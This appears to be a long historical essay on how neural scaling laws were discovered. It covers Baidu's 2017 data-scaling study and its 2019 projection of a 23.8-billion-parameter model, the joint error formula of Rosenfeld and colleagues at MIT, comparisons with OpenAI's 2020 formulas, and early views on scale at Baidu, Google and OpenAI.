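The team tested two kinds of word model, LSTMs with two or four layers and recurrent highway networks, which also read text in order but have a very different internal structure. It reported an exponent of −0.0656, give or take 1%, for both kinds, though an appendix lists −0.070 for the highway network. Going from two LSTM layers to four made the loss about 1.5% worse but didn't change the exponent.

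For the character models, the team compared two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters at each training step. The exponent was −0.0936 with plain stochastic gradient descent and −0.0954 with Adam, a more elaborate method, although Adam's loss was about 5% lower throughout. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 (which Dario Amodei, later a co-author of OpenAI's paper, had helped to build) had an exponent of −0.299, and a rival design with a different decoder had −0.296. In announcing the study, Baidu called the shared slope, or exponent, its most surprising finding.

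If all designs for a task share a slope, their learning curves never cross. An engineer can then compare designs on a small shard of the data, pick the winner and expect it to stay ahead at full scale. Bell Labs, by contrast, had built its method around the observation that curves do cross. Hestness and colleagues warned that the shard has to lie within the power-law region, and that a badly initialized network may do no better than guessing even when it has enough data to learn.

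The Baidu researchers' claim about architecture was broader than their evidence. Every language and speech network in these comparisons was recurrent, and the image tests all used ResNets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared LSTMs with transformers, each with the best split of compute between model size and data. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the gap widened with scale. They saw no such widening between Adam and stochastic gradient descent, or between an early transformer and a modern one.

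Gundlach and colleagues measured slopes against compute rather than data, in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so their finding does not directly refute Baidu's. It does suggest that the rule holds for most design changes but fails for the most important one, the move from recurrent networks to transformers. Someone who trusted the rule in 2018 would have expected the transformer's advantage to stay the same at every scale.

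Hestness and colleagues suspected that the exponent comes from the structure of the task, and they called on theorists to explain it. Theorists took about eight years to do so for language. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two properties of a text collection. One is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. The other is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and they report a close match with transformers trained on a dataset of simple stories and on one of Wikipedia articles. They say no earlier theory could predict these exponents for a modern language model.

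### How large a model each dataset needs

Baidu's second line relates the size of the best-performing network to the amount of training data. For word models with two LSTM layers and for the recurrent highway networks, the best size grew as the data raised to the power 0.69, within 5%. The exponent was 0.78 for four-layer LSTMs. For character models it was 0.78 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.92 with Adam, and for image networks it was 0.573. Because all these exponents are between 0 and 1, the best size grew with the data, but by a smaller factor.

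The team had expected this. They thought the exponent had to lie between 0.5 and 1. The lower limit comes from theoretical results on how much a network of a given size can learn. The 2019 paper gives a simpler argument for the upper limit. A model is useful because it compresses what it has seen, and if it had to grow as fast as the dataset, one might as well store the dataset. On this view, one starts with the dataset and makes the model just large enough to fit it.

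### A 23.8-billion-parameter model on paper

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used the two formulas in reverse, starting with a target error and solving for the amount of data needed to reach it, then for the model that would fit that data. They presented the results on February 18, 2019, at PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming, eleven months before OpenAI's paper. They were addressing hardware designers, who need to know years in advance what people will want to run.

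For word models they put the best existing loss at 3.37 nats per word, with 768 million words of training text. They set the target at 2.48 nats. Loss falls as *D*^(−0.066), so the data has to grow by

$$\left(\frac{3.37}{2.48}\right)^{1/0.066} \approx 104$$

which they rounded to 100. A hundred times 768 million is about 77 billion words. They used a size exponent of 0.68, so the model has to grow by 100^0.68, or about 23 times. Existing word models had roughly 1 billion parameters. More precisely, the fitted formula gives 1.04 billion for 768 million words and 23.8 billion for 77 billion words.

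They did the same for the other tasks. The last column gives the time that one accelerator about as powerful as Nvidia's V100 chip would need for one pass through the data.

| Task | Error, from and to | Data | Model | Projected parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word models | 3.37 to 2.48 nats per word | 100× | 23× | 23.8 billion | 84 years |
| Character models | 1.30 to 0.70 bits per character | 971× | 456× | 146 billion | 9,600 years |
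| Translation | 28% to 12% | 750× | 90× | 18.9 billion | 44 years |
| Speech | 9.5% to 4% | 33× | 6.6× | 727 million | 93 days |
| Images | 19.4% to 5% | 81× | 12× | 732 million | 84 days |

Speech and images looked achievable with existing methods. Language did not, because its small exponents mean that each reduction in loss requires so much more data. Google researchers had also imagined models of this size, and the paper cites their 2017 statement that they would like to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. Baidu added a prediction of the loss at a particular size.

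That prediction was fragile. The word models behind the formula had trained on at most 40% of a billion-word dataset, and the prediction was for about 250 times that much text. Over such a range, a small change in the exponent makes a large difference. With OpenAI's data exponent of 0.095, the same fall in loss would take 25 times as much text instead of 100. The team had also chosen its target of 2.48 nats because it is near the lower bound that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 for the unpredictability of English. A learning curve should flatten near that bound, as the team's own sketch of the three regions shows, but the formula they used sets no lower limit on the loss. If Shannon's estimate was about right, 100 times the data would not have been enough to reach the target.

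### From 84 years to a week

The 2019 paper then works through how one might train the word model fast enough to finish one pass through the 77 billion words in about seven days.

Baidu's researchers first shrank the output of the network's last recurrent layer before the step that scores every word in the vocabulary, which cut the estimated training time from 84 years to 2,707 days. They had assumed that the chip would run at 80% of its peak speed, which was too optimistic because large matrix multiplications have to fetch the same numbers from memory repeatedly. With a more realistic model of the chip's memory, the estimate rose to 4,671 days, so they had to make training 667 times faster to finish in a week.

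The usual solution is data parallelism. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, and after every step the chips combine their updates. With 1,024 chips, a pass would take 6.2 days. But each copy of the model, together with its intermediate results, needed about 126 gigabytes of memory, and a chip had 32. The team settled on 512 copies and spread each one across four chips, one for each layer. The embedding table was still too big for its chip, so they cut it into three pieces and placed two on neighboring chips. The final plan called for 2,048 chips, which would take 7.2 days per pass and use only 14.5% of their capacity for useful arithmetic.

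The starting figure of 84 years may be too high. It fits the rest of the paper's numbers only if each training sequence holds about 26 words, roughly one sentence, but takes as much computation as a sequence of 80. With sequences of 80 words, the time would fall to about 27 years. Either way, by early 2019 the researchers had a fairly detailed engineering plan for a language model of more than 20 billion parameters and a forecast of its loss, but they did not train the model.

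### The compute law that Baidu did not write down

Baidu's 2019 numbers nearly contain a compute law. The paper gives 481 operations per parameter for each training sequence of a word model, and in the 2017 experiments a sequence was 80 words long. That makes six operations per parameter per word, the same figure OpenAI would use. Compute for one pass is then 6 × *N* × *D*. On Baidu's path *N* grows as *D*^0.68, so compute grows as *D*^1.68. Substituting this into the data law gives

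$$L \propto D^{-0.066} \propto C^{-0.066/1.68} \approx C^{-0.039}$$

For character models, the same steps give an exponent of 0.049, compared with OpenAI's published value of 0.050. The match is partly luck, because the units of text differ and Baidu chose its model sizes to suit the data, not to save compute. But the equation has the same form, and anyone with the 2019 paper could have derived it in a few minutes.

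In 2017 Baidu's researchers wrote that each faster generation of hardware should bring a predictable improvement in accuracy. They did not plot loss against compute, probably because they calculated compute last. They started with an accuracy target and worked out how much data it required, then the model size, and finally the compute. Because the dataset already determined the model size, there was no compute budget to divide between the two, and the question behind OpenAI's allocation rule did not come up.

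The team was about as close to finding a model-size law. For speech recognition, it had plotted learning curves for three fixed network sizes. The network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. The error at which each curve levels off is the lowest that a network of that size can reach with plenty of data. Plotting those errors against the number of parameters would have given a model-size law, and fitting one equation to all the curves would have given a joint formula for data and model size. But the team had tested too few sizes to do this well for speech, and for language it reported only the best network on each shard of the training data.

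The Baidu team also worked with the wrong kind of network for the purpose. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but the 2019 paper still describes LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, as the state of the art for word models. Much of its advice to chip designers follows from the choice of recurrent networks, which need more memory than other designs and make poor use of fast arithmetic units. The team therefore asked for larger memories and caches, while noting that the industry was moving in the opposite direction.

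Baidu's goal also gave it little reason to spend decades of computing time on a language model. "Beyond Human-Level Accuracy", the 2019 paper, uses as its targets error rates that experts thought desirable in products, and the 2017 paper treats language models mainly as components of speech recognizers and translators. Nothing in either paper suggests that a language model with a loss of 2.48 nats would be able to do anything new, which would have been the best reason to build one.

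### Why Baidu and OpenAI disagreed about model size

The table shows the conflict that OpenAI's researchers had noted. According to Baidu, data has to grow faster than the model, while according to OpenAI it can grow more slowly.

| What the relation describes | Relation | Extra data for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu: the model size that does best on a given dataset | *N* ∝ *D*^0.68 | 30 times |
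| OpenAI: the data a given model needs to avoid overfitting | *D* ∝ *N*^0.74 | 5.5 times |
| OpenAI: the best use of a given compute budget | *N* ∝ *C*^0.73, *D* ∝ *C*^0.27 | 2.3 times |

Most of the apparent contradiction arises because each relation holds something different fixed. Baidu fixed the dataset and looked for the network with the lowest loss, regardless of how much training that took or how much the network overfitted. OpenAI's second relation fixes the compute budget, so a larger model gets less training. It does not show which model would reach the lowest loss if training were unlimited.

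The overfitting rule is closer to Baidu's relation, but it takes a fixed model size and gives the point at which more data would stop helping. Kaplan and colleagues put that point at about 5,000 × *N*^0.74 tokens for a model with *N* parameters. At the 1.4 tokens per word they report, any network above about 16 million parameters will overfit noticeably on 768 million words. Baidu's formula gives a much larger network for the same dataset, with about 1 billion parameters. Both results can be true, because a network that overfits may still do better than a smaller one that does not.

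That cannot be the whole explanation, though. A network too small to overfit improves when made larger, so the best size for a dataset should never be below the size at which overfitting begins. Baidu's line starts about 65 times as high as OpenAI's but rises more slowly, and the two meet at around 390 billion words and 72 billion parameters. Beyond that point, Baidu's best size would be below the size at which OpenAI's line says overfitting begins. At least one of the exponents must therefore depend on the kind of network, the way of counting parameters or the training method, and would have changed at larger scale.

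One likely reason for the disagreement is that the two groups counted parameters differently. OpenAI left the embedding table out of *N*, whereas the formula for model size in Baidu's 2019 paper includes both the embedding table and the equally large output layer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, these make up most of a small network's parameters. When a two-layer LSTM is widened from 100 units per layer to 1,000, its recurrent layers grow 100-fold but its total parameter count grows only 17-fold. If Baidu's totals in 2017 included the embedding and output layers, an exponent of 0.69 for the whole network could correspond to an exponent above 1 for the recurrent layers alone, as OpenAI's was. The character models provide a check, because with only 98 symbols their embedding and output layers are tiny. Their exponents of 0.78 and 0.92 were higher than that of the two-layer word models, as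 this explanation predicts, but still below 1. The difference in counting therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement.

Baidu switched off regularization for most of its experiments. OpenAI used a 10% rate of dropout (randomly disabling units during training) throughout, and acknowledged that it had not tuned this rate for different sizes of model and dataset. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of different sizes on a fixed set of 200 million tokens. With standard settings they found a best size, as Baidu had. A model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even when they tuned the number of passes through the data for each. They then also tuned weight decay, a form of regularization, and for the largest models the best setting was about 30 times stronger than usual. With this change, the loss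 followed a power law and kept falling up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they trained. OpenAI's joint formula also gives a larger model a lower loss at any fixed amount of data. The best size that Baidu measured for each dataset was partly a result of training without regularization, and a laboratory that used it to plan a much larger model could have chosen a size that was too small.

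## Rosenfeld and colleagues' joint formula of September 2019

The Baidu team had measured how error falls with data and how large a network each dataset needs, but it never wrote one equation for both. In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld, a doctoral student at MIT, published one with Amir Rosenfeld, Yonatan Belinkov and Nir Shavit. It predicts a model's error from the model's size and the number of training examples. The team fitted it to both image recognition and language. OpenAI's joint formula came out four months later. The delay without OpenAI is therefore zero for this component, provided the MIT formula serves the same purpose and the MIT team did not get the idea from OpenAI.

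### Nine datasets and a rule for shrinking the model

In his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) objects that Baidu had to search through many large models to find its curves, which took a prohibitive amount of computation. His team wanted to predict the error of a large model without training it or searching for the right design at full scale. So they chose a rule in advance for changing each model's size, usually by making its layers narrower or wider, and kept the learning rate, the regularization and every other setting fixed. A formula fitted this way predicts the error of one fully specified model at each size, which anyone can then build.

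The team used six image datasets and three language datasets. The largest image dataset was ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and the largest text dataset was WikiText-103, with 100 million words from Wikipedia. They halved each dataset five or six times. Starting from a standard model, they repeatedly cut the number of parameters by a factor of four, up to six times. On ImageNet, this gave seven model sizes and seven dataset sizes, for a total of 49 training configurations. For the smaller image datasets, they started from a network of 0.7 million parameters and both shrank and enlarged it.

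Their largest language model was a 41-million-parameter Transformer-XL, a variant of the transformer that carries information over from earlier stretches of text. The team used LSTMs with 20 million parameters for the other two language datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, which have at most two million words each. These counts exclude word embeddings, as OpenAI's did four months later.

The Transformer-XL models may have covered a much narrower range of sizes than the factor of 4,096 in the team's table, because the appendix describes shrinking only the inner dimension of the feed-forward layers. The attention layers would then have kept more than 10 million parameters in total, and the smallest model would have had at least a quarter of the parameters of the largest. If so, the fitted exponent for model size on WikiText-103 is misleading. The image networks do not have this problem,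 because halving the width of all their layers cuts the parameters by a factor of about four.

### From two curves to one formula

The team wrote *m* for model size and *n* for dataset size. The reasoning below uses *N* and *D* instead, as in OpenAI's formulas.

Hold the dataset fixed and enlarge the model. The error falls as a power of *N* and then levels off, at a height that depends on the dataset. Hold the model fixed and enlarge the dataset instead, and the error falls as a power of *D* until it levels off at a height that depends on the model:

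$$\varepsilon \approx b\,N^{-\beta} + \text{floor}(D) \qquad\qquad \varepsilon \approx a\,D^{-\alpha} + \text{floor}(N)$$

Both descriptions have to hold at once. For a very large model, the term *b N*^(−β) vanishes and only floor(*D*) remains. But a very large model also has a learning curve, so floor(*D*) must itself fall as *a D*^(−α), toward some constant *c* that neither resource can remove. The simplest expression with these properties is a sum:

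$$\tilde\varepsilon(N,D) = a\,D^{-\alpha} + b\,N^{-\beta} + c$$

The two patterns could hold even if *a*, *b* and the exponents varied with scale. The team assumed they were constant, and Rosenfeld presents the result as a good approximation, without claiming it is the true law.

The sum goes wrong for tiny models and tiny datasets, where it grows without limit. Real error cannot do that, because a model that has learned nothing can still guess. On ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The team therefore wrapped the sum in a second function, which they call an envelope. They define it with complex numbers, but it amounts to

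$$\varepsilon(N,D) = \varepsilon_0\,\frac{\tilde\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\tilde\varepsilon^2+\eta^2}}$$

where ε₀ is the error from guessing and η sets the point at which learning begins to show. When the sum is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays near ε₀. When the sum is much smaller than η, the error is roughly ε₀/η times the sum, and the power laws come through almost unchanged. Multiplying *a*, *b*, *c* and η by the same number changes nothing, so the team set *a* to 1. That leaves five constants to fit for images. For language there are six, because the team fitted ε₀ too.

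Rosenfeld says that they chose this envelope only for convenience.

### A worked prediction

For ImageNet the team's appendix gives α = 0.75, β = 0.61, *b* = 0.76, *c* = 3.63 and η = 18.50. These values make sense only if *N* and *D* are fractions of the full model and the full dataset, since raw counts would give an error of about 19% for every configuration in the grid. Take a network with one sixteenth of the full model's 25.5 million parameters, trained on one eighth of the images:

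- The data term is (1/8)^(−0.75), or 4.76.
- The size term is 0.76 × (1/16)^(−0.61), or 4.12.
- Adding the constant 3.63 gives a sum of 12.51.
- The envelope turns this into 0.999 × 12.51/√(12.51² + 18.50²), or 0.56.

The network should therefore mislabel about 56% of new images. The same steps give the other three corners of the grid:

| | One eighth of the images | All the images |
|---|---|---|
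| One sixteenth of the parameters | 56% | 43% |
| All the parameters | 44% | 28% |

The formula also predicts the error for configurations that nobody could train. The predicted error is 24% for a network of unlimited size trained on the full dataset, 23% for the full-size network trained on unlimited images, and 19% when both are unlimited. An engineer could see from this that neither more images nor a bigger network alone would help very much.

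These constants come from a fit to all 49 configurations, so the example shows how the formula works but does not test it.

### Fit and extrapolation

The team tested the formula by calculating the difference between each predicted and measured error as a percentage of the measured error. When they fitted the formula across all scales, the mean and standard deviation of these differences were both under 2% on ImageNet and WikiText-103. On the other datasets, the standard deviation was larger but below 5%. They also tried two more image architectures on CIFAR100, each with two optimizers, and the standard deviation was under 6% for all of them.

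Extrapolation is a harder test. For ImageNet, the team fitted the constants using only models with up to one sixteenth of the parameters and samples with up to one eighth of the images, then predicted the error of every configuration larger in both respects. The predictions were 4.5% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. The equivalent test on WikiText-103 gave an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.7%.

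On the ImageNet grid, the team used 20 configurations to predict six. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average, so the standard deviation is more informative. Even so, the team had used only small runs to forecast the error of a model 16 times larger, trained on eight times the data. Bell Labs had extrapolated only to larger datasets, by a factor of five.

The method failed where the small runs had learned almost nothing. On the three smallest image datasets, many of the scaled-down models did little better than guessing, so their errors could not show how fast the error would fall at larger scales. A laboratory using the formula had to make its small runs large enough to do clearly better than guessing.

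The constants fitted to WikiText-103 imply that loss would not fall below about 3.2 nats per word, even with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Baidu's researchers had aimed for 2.48, which is near Shannon's lower bound for English. The two figures are for different text and vocabularies, but the gap is large, and a floor estimated from a 32-fold range of data deserves little trust, even if the formula can predict loss well over the next factor of ten.

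### Compared with OpenAI's formula

Kaplan and colleagues also designed their formula from principles. Both teams wanted their formulas to reduce to separate curves for model size and data, but their other requirements differed.

| | MIT, September 2019 | OpenAI, January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Core of the formula | *D*^(−α) + *bN*^(−β) + *c* | (*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)^0.74 + *D*<sub>c</sub>/*D* |
| What is done to the core | An envelope that caps error at guessing | Raised to the power 0.103 |
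| Irreducible error | Yes | No |
| Constants to fit | 5 or 6 | 4 |
| Tasks | Images and language | Language |
| Largest language model | 41 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Largest text dataset | 100 million words | About 16 billion words |

In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI give a symmetric formula that is closer to MIT's than the one they chose. Size and data each have a free exponent inside a bracket, and the whole bracket has another exponent. Setting that outer exponent to 1 gives MIT's sum without the floor. They rejected the symmetric formula because it needs an additional constant and breaks their principle about whole powers of 1/*D*, which they based on the idea that overfitting should follow the variance of the dataset, which falls as 1/*D*. The MIT team left the data exponent free and got values between 0.40 and 1.10, including 0.75 for ImageNet and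 0.74 for WikiText-103, which is some evidence against OpenAI's assumption.

MIT's and OpenAI's results were closer than their data exponents suggest. MIT's exponent of 0.74 for WikiText-103 applies only to the part of the error above a floor, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.095. For a model with 41 million parameters trained on 100 million words (roughly 140 million of OpenAI's tokens), doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by 0.7% according to the MIT constants and by 1.0% according to OpenAI's. Doubling the data lowers it by 2.8% and 4.9%, respectively. The text, the tokens and the training methods all differed, so I would not expect closer agreement. Both formulas imply that this model had too little data and that a bigger one would barely have helped.

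DeepMind's researchers returned to the plain sum in 2022, with the formula *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β. This is the core of the MIT formula in different symbols, without the envelope. Dropping the envelope is reasonable for large language models, which are far better than guessing, but it means that enlarging the model reduces the error by the same amount however much data there is. In the ImageNet example, enlarging the network sixteenfold removes 12 percentage points of error with one eighth of the images and 15 points with all of them. The envelope produces that interaction, and OpenAI's outer exponent produces a similar one. Videau and colleagues' later tests suggest that such an interaction improves predictions, so the MIT team may have been lucky in the envelope they chose for convenience.

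The MIT formula mostly supports OpenAI in its dispute with Baidu over model size. Rosenfeld derives the largest amount of data that is still useful to a model of a given size by finding when the data term becomes negligible next to the size term. That amount grows as *N*^(β/α). The exponent is 0.81 for ImageNet and 0.76 for WikiText-103, compared with 0.74 in OpenAI's overfitting rule. Data can therefore grow more slowly than the model, whereas Baidu had found that it must grow faster.

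The MIT results offer less support for OpenAI's claim about shape. On the CIFAR10 image dataset, the team varied width at several fixed depths and depth at several fixed widths, and the formula fitted both cases about equally well. Rosenfeld concludes that error depends on width and depth separately, not on the parameter count itself. But a good fit in both cases does not show whether two networks with the same parameter count and different proportions reach the same error, which OpenAI tested directly for transformers.

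### The compute question, posed but not pursued

The MIT team's 2019 paper observes that training compute is proportional to *N* × *D* when the number of passes through the data is fixed, and proposes finding the pair with the smallest product that still reaches a given error. The paper does not solve this problem, but Rosenfeld gives the solution in his thesis two years later. The team published no curve of error against compute and no measured rule for dividing a compute budget.

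The algebra is short. At the cheapest point, a 1% increase in the model and a 1% cut in the data leave compute unchanged, and they must leave the error unchanged too, or a better split would exist. The size term falls by β% and the data term rises by α%, so the condition is

$$\alpha\,D^{-\alpha} = \beta\,b\,N^{-\beta}$$

It follows that *D* grows as *N*^(β/α), and that the best model size grows as *C*^(α/(α+β)). Nobody on the team seems to have put their own constants into that last expression. Doing so gives the following exponents:

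| Dataset | α (data) | β (size) | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.75 | 0.61 | *C*^0.55 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.66 | 0.53 | *C*^0.55 |
| CIFAR100 | 0.70 | 0.51 | *C*^0.58 |
| Aircraft | 1.10 | 0.83 | *C*^0.57 |
| UCF101 | 0.93 | 0.54 | *C*^0.63 |
| DTD | 0.40 | 1.16 | *C*^0.26 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.74 | 0.56 | *C*^0.57 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.81 | 0.34 | *C*^0.70 |
| WikiText-2 | 1.01 | 0.22 | *C*^0.82 |

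For the largest image dataset and the largest text dataset, the exponents are closer to the later consensus of about 0.5 than OpenAI's 0.73 was. This does not deserve much weight, because the nine values range from 0.26 to 0.82, the one for WikiText-103 depends on the doubtful parameter counts, and the models trained on their data many times, whereas large language models usually train on most of their text only once. The table does show that a reader in late 2019 could have derived an allocation rule from published numbers in an afternoon, without training any models.

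In 2019 Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested using the formula to compare designs at small scale, and to scale models and datasets down without losing accuracy. Rosenfeld's next project, which first appeared in 2020, was a scaling law for pruning, the removal of unneeded weights from a trained network. In his thesis he calls the computational cost of deep learning "unscalable" and looks for learning methods that would escape the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, looked at similar curves and recommended bigger models. The difference matters for the counterfactual because a group that sees the cost of scale as the problem is unlikely to spend its next grant on a model a thousand times larger, even if it could get the hardware.

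### Whether the two teams worked independently

The MIT team could almost certainly have found its formula without OpenAI, which is the important point for estimating the delay. Its paper appeared before Kaplan and colleagues had published anything on the subject. The idea could have reached MIT from OpenAI only through private contact, and there is no sign of any. The MIT paper cites no work from OpenAI. The MIT team thanks seven people for discussions and the OpenAI team thanks eleven, but no name is on both lists.

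It is harder to rule out that the MIT paper influenced OpenAI's. The OpenAI team had four months to read the MIT paper, and they were still revising their own during that time, since it cites a Google paper from October 2019. They say they completed the work before the MIT paper appeared, but no dated record of the experiments supports this. Their bibliography lists the MIT paper twice, under one label for a sentence in the main text and another for the footnote. It looks like two people added it late without noticing each other's entry, which fits the claim that the paper reached the team near the end.

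The formulas are better evidence. If Kaplan and colleagues had started from MIT's version, they would have had little reason to drop the irreducible error, which they knew must exist, or to replace free exponents with an assumption they described as speculative. They also derived their allocation rule from training steps and batch sizes, which have no counterpart in the MIT paper, rather than by the shorter route through *N* × *D*.

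Rosenfeld's account is compatible with this. He writes that "following our work" OpenAI presented very similar results for language modelling and corroborated them at a much larger scale. "Following" could simply mean that OpenAI published later, and he does not accuse anyone of borrowing. His description and OpenAI's footnote can both be true if OpenAI finished its experiments first but MIT published first.

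Both teams cite Baidu's 2017 study, Banko and Brill's work from 2001 and the EfficientNet paper of May 2019, which had made scaling networks by a fixed rule a prominent topic. The teams worked independently, but this shared literature makes the near-coincidence less surprising. Once Baidu had shown that error follows a power law in the amount of data, and that the error of a fixed network eventually levels off, an equation for both data and model size was an obvious next step for anyone willing to train a few dozen models. The MIT team took that step on ordinary academic datasets, with language models about a fortieth the size of OpenAI's largest.

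## What researchers inside the laboratories believed

The MIT team had a joint formula but no plan to build a model a thousand times larger. Some people at Baidu, Google and OpenAI did want much larger models, and several have since described how early they saw scaling coming. Their accounts help estimate how much later scaling laws would have been found without OpenAI only if these people held the relevant belief. "Believing in scale" can mean believing that bigger models trained on more data do better, that the gains are predictable, or that a laboratory should spend accordingly. Someone who believes only the first will build a bigger model and see what happens. Training dozens of small models and fitting a curve to them, as OpenAI did, requires believing that the gains are predictable.

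Papers, dated posts and emails are the best evidence of what researchers thought, because the writers did not yet know how things would turn out. Interviews from 2023 onward are weaker evidence, but they are the only evidence for some parts of the history.

Hestness and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their December 2017 study that it was "widely believed" that larger training sets and models should improve accuracy. They took this belief as their starting point and presented their measurements as the new contribution.

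### Speech recognition at Baidu

Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, joined Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in late 2014. He later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded the AI company Anthropic. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, he recalled looking at Baidu's speech network and wondering what would happen if he made it bigger, gave it more layers and added data. He treated these as separate settings, and the models kept improving as he increased them, but he said he "didn't measure things precisely in those days."

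His team measured the effect of one of the dials, the amount of training data, in *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015). They trained the same network design on random samples of different sizes from their 12,000 hours of English speech, and reported that its word error rate "decreases with a power law", by about 40% for every tenfold increase in data. The table compares the error rates they measured on ordinary recordings with the 40% rule, calculated backwards from the largest run, and with a power law that levels off at 5.6%.

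| Hours of speech | Measured error | 40% rule | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 23.5% | 29.2% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 14.1% | 13.8% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The 40% rule fits only the upper part of the range. The error fell by 53% between 120 and 1,200 hours, then by 39% between 1,200 and 12,000. Baidu's later experiments suggest that gains shrink in this way when the network's size is fixed. The curve with a floor fits much better, but it has three constants fitted to only five points, and the same method is off by up to 1.4 percentage points on the noisy recordings. For 120,000 hours of speech, the 40% rule predicts an error of 5.1%, while the curve with a floor predicts 6.6%.

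Amodei and colleagues at the Silicon Valley AI Lab wrote more cautiously of an "approximate power law" on their conference poster for *Deep Speech 2*. They plotted error against hours of audio on logarithmic axes but against model size on linear ones, which made a power law in model size harder to spot. Error rates fell from 10.6% to 7.8% across four networks of the same type, with 18 to 100 million parameters. A power law with an exponent of −0.18 fits all four error rates to within 3%, but the researchers concluded only that performance improves consistently with size.

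Two other results in Baidu's 2015 paper bear on OpenAI's later claims. The error on noisy recordings stayed about 60% higher than the error on ordinary ones however much data the network had, so the two curves ran roughly parallel. OpenAI later found a similar pattern when it tested its language models on different kinds of text. The other result conflicts with OpenAI's claim that a network's shape matters little. With the parameter count held at 38 million, going from one recurrent layer to seven cut the error from 14.4% to 9.5%. Researchers who had learned about scale from these networks would have expected shape to matter a good deal.

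Amodei's recollection therefore understates what his team knew about data, but it is about right for model size. He may have been thinking of his own first experiments, which came before the paper. The author list is alphabetical, so his name coming first doesn't indicate who ran the data experiment.

Amodei was also less of an outsider at Baidu than the story suggests. The laboratory's first speech paper, Hannun and colleagues' *Deep Speech*, appeared in December 2014, within weeks of his arrival, and its subtitle begins "Scaling up". The system had a word error rate of 19.1% on a noisy test, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial systems. In the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he credits the setting, saying that his job was to make the best speech recognizer he could, with plenty of data and GPUs, whereas a postdoc has to come up with something that seems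 clever and new.

Researchers who wanted more scale for speech recognition did not necessarily want it for everything. Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's AI research, told Fortune in September 2015 that learning from labelled examples was a very narrow form of learning, and that "we just haven't figured out the right ideas yet" for other forms. He gave this as a reason to discount talk of superintelligence. Amodei says he too at first assumed that the pattern of improvement with scale was specific to speech.

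### Google's very large language models

Google had built very large language models by early 2017. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Rafal Jozefowicz, Oriol Vinyals, Mike Schuster, Noam Shazeer and Yonghui Wu trained LSTMs on a billion words of news. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 30 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing among 30 equally likely words. The best earlier single model had a perplexity of 51.3, and theirs reached 30.0 with about a billion parameters. They remarked that their best models were the largest they could fit in a GPU's memory.

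Their results also show how easily researchers could miss a scaling law for model size. Three of their smaller networks had 0.82, 0.82 and 0.83 billion total parameters, yet their perplexities were 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7. The networks differed in the width of the recurrent layer, which hardly affected the total because nearly all the parameters were in the embedding tables for a vocabulary of about 800,000 words. On a plot of loss against total parameters, these three points form a nearly vertical line. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI later avoided the problem by leaving embeddings out of the count.

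Shazeer and six colleagues went further in January 2017 with *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They built a layer from thousands of small sub-networks, called experts, and used only a few of them for each word. This let them add parameters while keeping the computation per word about the same. Their best model on a corpus of 100 billion words had 68 billion parameters, and its perplexity was 39% lower than that of an ordinary model using equal computation. A model with 137 billion parameters did worse than the 68-billion one. Their goal was a trillion-parameter model, which Baidu's researchers would cite in 2019, and they wrote that more hardware should make it possible.

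Shazeer's group clearly believed that bigger was better. It wanted a trillion-parameter model, hundreds of times larger than anything OpenAI trained for the 2020 study, but did not forecast how good that model would be. Its design also avoided the increase in computation that OpenAI would recommend, since it was meant to make models larger without using more computation per word. Google had the hardware, the data and the ambition in 2017, but it seems to have lacked someone who wanted to know the shape of the curve relating performance to scale, or at least someone who published it.

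### What OpenAI's founders and staff wrote in 2017

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, stated a strong version of the belief before the company existed. In a December 2014 talk on machine translation, while he was at Google, he promised that with a large dataset and a very big network, "success is guaranteed", a line quoted in Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs*. Amodei met Sutskever shortly before OpenAI started and remembers him saying that "the models, they just want to learn". This persuaded Amodei that what he had seen in speech was general. He also thinks Sutskever may have been the first to hold the view.

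A better record of Sutskever's thinking is an email he sent on July 12, 2017 to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, two other founders of OpenAI. It became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company. Sutskever wrote that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had needed modern hardware to work. He thought breakthroughs came from models that took a week or so to train, so the available hardware determined which breakthroughs were possible. He believed no amount of cleverness would produce general intelligence without fast enough computers. He also estimated how many GPUs Google Brain and Facebook had. He was making a case for buying computers, but he did not estimate what ten times as many would achieve.

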